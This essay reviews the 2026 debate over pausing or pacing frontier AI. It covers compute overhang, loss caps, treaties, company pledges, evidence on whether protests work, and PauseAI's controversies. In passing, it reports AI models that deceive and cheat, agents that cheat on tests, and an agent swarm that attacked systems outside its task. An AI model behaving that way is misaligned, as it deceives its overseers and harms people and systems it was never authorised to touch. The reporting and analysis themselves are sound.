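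If better methods caused most of this, a cap on computing power has become less effective and riskier to lift. Suppose in the example that methods improved fourfold a year instead of 1.9-fold. Effective power would rise 16-fold during a two-year freeze. The jump at the end would still be 1.7-fold, but it would start from a much higher level, where a further increase is more likely to cross a dangerous threshold. After a complete halt, the jump would be 28-fold, though the halt would presumably slow research on methods too, since people could no longer test their ideas on the largest models.

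Another possible explanation for OpenAI's curve is an overhang that built up without any pause, which is awkward for advocates. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and scaled up quickly using computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know it is right. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on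 a small amount of text.

Developers who cannot make progress in one way put their effort into another. During those two years, OpenAI improved its models with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

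Pachocki proposes limiting loss instead of computing power. Companies would agree on a minimum loss and promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This is close to Sevilla's moving line, but the limit would move with progress on safety instead of on a schedule. It would also restrict gains from better pretraining methods, which a cap on computing power misses. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed the idea, but saw drawbacks. Two of these, in Lorica's summary, are that companies would push harder on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

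The second is the overhang objection again, from a company that favours slowing down. Tying the limit to safety milestones also means that nobody knows in advance how long it will last, or therefore how large an overhang will build up.

### Whether the time would be useful

Belrose also argued that a pause would hinder alignment research, which depends on testing ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause in 2023 would have confined researchers to GPT-4, which Belrose thought was already well aligned. Before GPT-3 in 2020, the field had almost nothing realistic to study, and Belrose thought it mostly produced theories that later proved irrelevant or misleading.

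Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees about 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares working on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them, and he thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. If researchers need capable models to study, Belrose's argument now supports a delay, because they can make much better use of one than they could have in 2023.

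Belrose was also optimistic because researchers can read and change every number inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a brain, and because progress seemed likely to stay gradual unless a pause disrupted it. Neither reason looks as strong in 2026. Amodei describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He also says progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows an earlier sign of this trend, with the length of tasks that models can reliably complete doubling every four months, down from seven. If progress is becoming sudden anyway, critics cannot simply compare a sudden jump after a pause with steady progress without one.

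That only partly defends the case for pausing. Elmore told the Future of Life Institute that a pause needs a cushion between current systems and dangerous ones. If developers were already very close to a dangerous system, someone might build it with existing chips and slightly better algorithms, and watching the likely culprits might then be wiser than enforcing a pause. She meant this as a reason to start early. Three years later, anyone proposing a pause has to consider whether developers are still far enough from a dangerous system for one to work.

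### Rivals and the treaty

Alexander's objection that rivals such as China would gain ground if they kept going applies even to a perfectly designed limit. Belrose expected countries outside the agreement to try to leap ahead, less cautious researchers to work for them remotely, and illegal laboratories to open inside the countries that had paused. Belrose also thought governments might eventually be tempted to attack data centres abroad.

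PauseAI asks for an international treaty, so this objection doesn't apply to the policy it wants. Belrose anticipated that reply, arguing that governments are unlikely to agree on a treaty because each could gain so much by staying out or cheating, and that campaigns for a global pause may produce a national one instead. If governments did agree, Belrose argued, the body enforcing the ban would need so much power that it might become a permanent tyranny. Belrose therefore opposes both national and global pauses.

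Elmore's model is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which relies on member states for enforcement and has not required a world government. Belrose's comparison is to the earlier race to build the bomb. The history supports both of them, since five countries had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty let those five keep their weapons, whereas a pause on frontier AI would have to stop the leading countries, which is much harder than stopping the others. Elmore concedes that AI would be more difficult to monitor and that enforcement might need an agency with technical expertise. She thinks an agreement between the United States and China alone would achieve a lot.

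She also recalls that when China discussed a pause at a United Nations session, others accused it of trying to manipulate the rules because it was behind. Companies in the lead are accused of doing so because they are ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it.

### What the companies said and did in 2026

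Anthropic made the first of the year's main statements in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The original wording, quoted in full in Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), is more guarded. Anthropic thought it would be good for the world "to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing. Given a reliable way to check on other developers, it expected to slow down or pause if those near the frontier verifiably did so too. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) reports its warning that a one-sided slowdown could backfire if less careful developers continued. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes a passage saying that a meaningful pause would need several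 well-funded laboratories in several countries, and regards the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

Pachocki went further in September, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (reproduced in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a safety standard. According to Mowshowitz (2026, *An Alien Mind*), he also said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but could not solve the problem alone. The same day, OpenAI reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work (Constantin 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

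Within days, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries coordinate, then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Unlike PauseAI, he was not asking for a pause, and in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

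The companies did much less than they said, though Anthropic took some steps. It began working with embedded evaluators and delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, using some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If a new model arrived every six months, 14 days would be about 8% of the interval, and 60 to 90 days would be between a third and a half. The newspaper attributes the shorter wait to competition and investor pressure.

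OpenAI's clearest action was to publish its loss figures. Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors where the company stood, which was a disadvantage for OpenAI, but it didn't slow anything down. The American and Chinese governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline may help them build trust, but it doesn't limit what either country can develop.

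This record gives the critics a good deal of support. The company that worried publicly about one-sided slowdowns carried one out but kept it short. Still, it slowed down before there was any treaty or any way to check on rivals, which the pure arms-race account would not predict. The slowdown may also do little to change the competition, since a six-week delay is unlikely to decide which country leads in AI.

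### Evidence that would change minds

Comparing OpenAI with companies that kept scaling up pretraining while it was stuck would best show whether overhang explains its jump. If their loss also began to fall much faster in early 2026, stored-up progress is a poor explanation, and critics lose their best recent example of overhang. If only OpenAI's loss fell faster, advocates should worry about overhang more than Elmore did, because two years were enough to produce it.

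Critics should concede some of their argument about rivals if a major Chinese developer let in outside inspectors and delayed a large training run because its American competitors had done the same. If Anthropic delayed and a competitor overtook it, advocates could dismiss that as evidence against them, since they never wanted one company to stop alone. They would find it much harder to dismiss a case in which a signatory secretly trained a frontier model under a treaty that gave inspectors full access.

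## Does advocacy work, or does it backfire?

Even if slowing AI would make it safer, campaigning for a slowdown could be a mistake. Critics fear that protest will drive away the people who would have to agree to a pause, or lead to something quite different from what the protesters wanted.

### How campaigning could do harm

Elmore's greatest worry was that AI risk would become a partisan issue, but the public doesn't seem to have divided that way yet. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that political ideology made no difference to support for regulating AI. Organisers lean more to the left. Elmore's protection against partisanship was a broad coalition, but the partners Irreplaceable lists for its October walkout include the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, and no obviously conservative group.

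Campaigners may also antagonise companies and officials who were already cooperating. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* calls chants such as "Anthropic sucks!" juvenile and thinks they are unlikely to build the relationships a solution needs. Elmore replies with her argument from animal welfare, that companies concede more to polite negotiators when they fear someone worse. People inside the companies haven't turned against the idea of slowing down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that even senior executives signed the employees' appeal for tools to pace AI research, though they may have done so despite the protests.

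A third danger is that the movement loses focus as it grows. At the London march in February 2026, Fournes told the crowd that they had come with different concerns, including labour, art and democracy, and did not agree on everything, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. The marcher who wrote *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, but is otherwise enthusiastic about AI and thinks the complaints about its water use are "dumb". The writer had mixed feelings about the march, which was their first protest. Pull The Plug, which helped to organise that march, held another in December. Its appeal, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, covers copyright, surveillance, misinformation and the environment, but not extinction.

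Da Rui and Fournes count drift and polarisation among the strongest objections to their work, and they guard against them mainly by organising around a single demand. They also use the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A coalition of everyone with a grievance against AI is larger but less united. A government could satisfy many of its members with a copyright law and stricter planning rules for data centres, without slowing frontier AI.

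Finally, advocacy might help the AI industry. Politicians who hear that AI is immensely powerful may want more of it, and critics argue that early warnings about superintelligence helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meindertsma answers that everyone has already learned how powerful AI could be from ChatGPT and the billions of dollars invested in AI, so staying quiet would no longer keep it secret.

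Companies could also shape the rules advocates demand to protect their own lead. Elmore's position is weaker here, because well-funded lobbyists get their chance when legislators rewrite a draft, as she expects them to do with any draft they receive. But asking for a pause at least gives voters a simple way to judge the result, since they can see whether development stopped.

### What studies of protest have found

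People tend to protest where their cause is already popular, so simply comparing places with and without protests can't show that the protests changed anything. Some researchers instead compare places where it unexpectedly rained on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to politics, so later differences between the wet and dry places probably come from the protests.

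Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do political protests matter*, applied this method to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country in April 2009. In counties where it rained on the day of the rallies, the Republican share of the vote was later about one percentage point lower. Rain that day did not predict how the same counties had voted in 2008, before the movement existed, and rain on other dates had almost no comparable effect. The estimate implies about 12.6 extra Republican votes per protester.

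*Do protests work*, a review by a writer who discloses a donation to PauseAI US, considers only natural experiments of this kind and finds five. The writer puts the chance that protests work, at least in certain contexts, at 90%. Combining the results for the Tea Party, the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day in 1970 gives an average gain of 1.59 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.48, so the true average would probably lie between about 0.6 and 2.5 points. For Earth Day, the calculation uses attitudes to the environment instead of votes. The writer left out a study of Black Lives Matter because its method also found an "effect" a month before the protests began.

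All three of those movements were peaceful. In a study of American protests in the 1960s, Omar Wasow found that violent ones reduced support for their cause. With violent and nonviolent protests pooled, the review's average gain falls to 1.06 points with a standard error of 0.78, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The favourable result therefore depends on analysing peaceful protests separately, though Wasow's finding is a good reason to do so.

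Evidence from France is similar. *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It* (2022) used differences in rainfall to estimate the effect of the 2002 rallies against the presidential candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen, and found that larger rallies reduced both his vote and the number of people who didn't vote. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* reports shifts of roughly 2–5% in opinion and voting, but much more mixed effects on policy.

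These results don't transfer directly to AI campaigns. Tea Party supporters could vote Republican and Le Pen's opponents could vote for Jacques Chirac, whereas supporters of a pause have no obvious party to vote for. AI protests are also tiny. If each of 300 marchers in London moved as many votes as a Tea Party protester, together they would move about 3,800 in a country where nearly 29 million people voted in 2024. For now, the case for AI protests has to rest on the recruits, press coverage and political meetings they produce.

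There is little research on AI protests. *Go Mobilize* (2023) found no significant work on whether they were effective and looked instead to the European campaigns against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on AI protests since. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people react badly to talk of extinction, and finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings increased public interest in regulation. That argument looks weaker since September 2026, when a warning about extinction was followed by PauseAI's largest surge of support.

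### Whether disruptive groups help moderate ones

Elmore's animal-welfare example relies on the radical flank effect, in which a movement's most confrontational groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments. Participants first read about a group whose tactics were either peaceful or extreme, such as blocking traffic and dousing meat lorries with blood. They then all read the same description of a moderate group.

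*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a test in France of actions ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two smaller experiments in Australia and Britain. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* compares British surveys from before and after Just Stop Oil, a disruptive climate group, blocked the M25 motorway around London.

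| Study | People | Disruptive group | Moderate groups | The cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | About 1,100 | Support fell from 3.94 to 2.99 | Support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 | – |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | About 1,650 | – | Support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 | – |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | Support fell | No gain | Support for climate policies fell |
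| Anthropocene Magazine | 178 and 511 | Support fell | No loss for the wider movement | No loss |
| *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* | British public | – | Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9% | Opinion on climate policy polarised |

The disruptive group lost support in every study that measured it. The benefit to moderates is small and may not be real. In both of Simpson's experiments it was about a seventh of a standard deviation, and in the first the disruptive group lost four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Participants read about the two groups within minutes, which the researchers acknowledge may have sharpened the contrast. The French study had the largest sample and found no benefit. The Just Stop Oil surveys had no comparison group of people who missed the protests, but the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive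 protest, cites the published version as evidence for the effect in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026).

Asking people how protests affect them is not a very good way to measure their effect. In *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said disruption lowered their support for tackling climate change, and 13% said it raised their support. But reminding people of the protests did not change their beliefs about the climate.

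In Simpson's first experiment, extreme tactics raised support for the moderate group, but extreme demands did not. This is awkward for Elmore, because PauseAI US rejects extreme tactics and expects to do most of its good by demanding a full pause, which it hopes will make more moderate measures possible. But the experiment measured support for a group, and a legislator deciding how to vote on a bill might respond differently.

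### What the public wants

Pausing AI was popular in early polls. In 2023, YouGov found that 58–61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording, and a replication by the research group Rethink Priorities found 51%. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that a British poll by YouGov and ControlAI that year found 60% in favour of a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

Public opinion remains favourable in 2026. People in all seven countries covered by *Governing Artificial Intelligence* preferred safety to innovation, and on average they preferred international rules to national ones. By October most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But these results don't show how much AI matters to voters compared with prices or healthcare. Politicians can safely ignore a view that most voters hold but few vote on, and PauseAI's whole strategy depends on getting more of the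 people who hold this view to vote on it.

### Protests and their results since 2023

PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, drew two people, according to Joseph Miller, who was one of them and was interviewed for *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Future Humanism reports that a few dozen people came to the same office in June 2025. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 people at its march on 28 February 2026, while Future Humanism put the number at about 500.

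KQED counted rallies in 50 cities and college campuses during the American walkout on 20 October, but only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. On 21 November, PauseAI marched from the BBC to Downing Street. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts turnout at around 1,000. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reporting from London in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, gives only "hundreds", which is the safer figure.

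The marches have grown from a very low base, but they are still small compared with the interest people have shown online. Foot reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Even if 1,000 people marched in November, that was at most one for every twenty who had signed up.

PauseAI UK's best claim to a concrete result concerns Google DeepMind, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving access to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In August 2025, about 60 British politicians signed a letter, organised by PauseAI UK, that accused Google of breaking its safety commitments. *One year of PauseAI UK* points out that a couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Several signatories also spoke in a parliamentary debate in December that PauseAI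 UK had helped to organise.

Google changed the practice that the letter complained about, which is stronger evidence than a general shift in mood. But the letter also brought press coverage, the institute had its own reasons to push for access, and Google may have planned to provide it anyway. A statement from someone involved in Google's decision would be better evidence than the order of events. It is easier to credit the campaign with the debate, though a debate of that kind doesn't change the law.

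The conference at the European Parliament in February 2026 produced less: a Belgian chapter, and sympathy from Saskia Bricmont without a promise to act.

News events, rather than advocacy, may explain much of the political movement in 2026. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers attribute their new urgency to recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. PauseAI's own surge followed the same news and Jacob Coxon's warning. Campaigners can reasonably reply that a group has to exist before anyone can join it. On that view, protests matter mainly as preparation, and their effect will be hard to measure until a government has to decide whether to act.

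### Attacks on OpenAI

In April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. According to PauseAI, none contained an explicit call to violence. PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate group that protests at company offices, condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called such attacks morally wrong as well as contrary to the group's aims.

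Five months earlier, OpenAI had told its staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a Stop AI co-founder was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. He and the other co-founder had once been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. He also thought that ignoring their concerns could feed extremism. Both could be right, because peaceful groups give frightened people something lawful to do but also spread the belief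 that frightens them. A handful of cases can't show which effect is larger.

### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

Elmore is strict about obeying the law but speaks harshly about people at AI companies. In 2026, PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership over that harshness. It said campaigners should condemn harmful actions without attacking anyone's character. It argued that such attacks go against its commitment to nonviolence and drive away people it needs to persuade.

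Elmore believes it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them, and that politeness makes this criticism too easy to ignore. She argues that in an emergency, an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing somebody's mind, and that public criticism of individuals also brings in donations and volunteers. She has also argued that the developers should face Nuremberg-style trials after an AI disaster. Some readers took this as a threat, while others replied that societies use courts instead of violence.

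Eliezer Yudkowsky thought PauseAI had legitimate reasons for the break and said that in its place he would probably change the group's name. One person had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed it endorsed Elmore's approach. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an attendee at a PauseAI conference was pleasantly surprised by how reasonable the group's strategy and messages were. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that the movement's reputation was putting off some potential recruits.

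Other people, including some who agreed that Elmore goes too far, thought PauseAI had chosen a bad rule. They argued that people's actions are evidence of their character, so a movement should make its accusations accurate and well reasoned instead of forbidding them. A podcaster who shares many of Elmore's views said her bluntness made it easier for others to speak frankly.

The protest experiments don't settle this dispute, because they tested blockades and vandalism, not moral criticism of individuals. But they do suggest why the break might help PauseAI. A moderate group can benefit from a radical one only if the public can tell them apart. Simpson and colleagues note that moderates may gain by openly breaking with radicals, while opponents try to link the two. PauseAI has now broken with PauseAI US, but the groups will be easy to link as long as they share a name.
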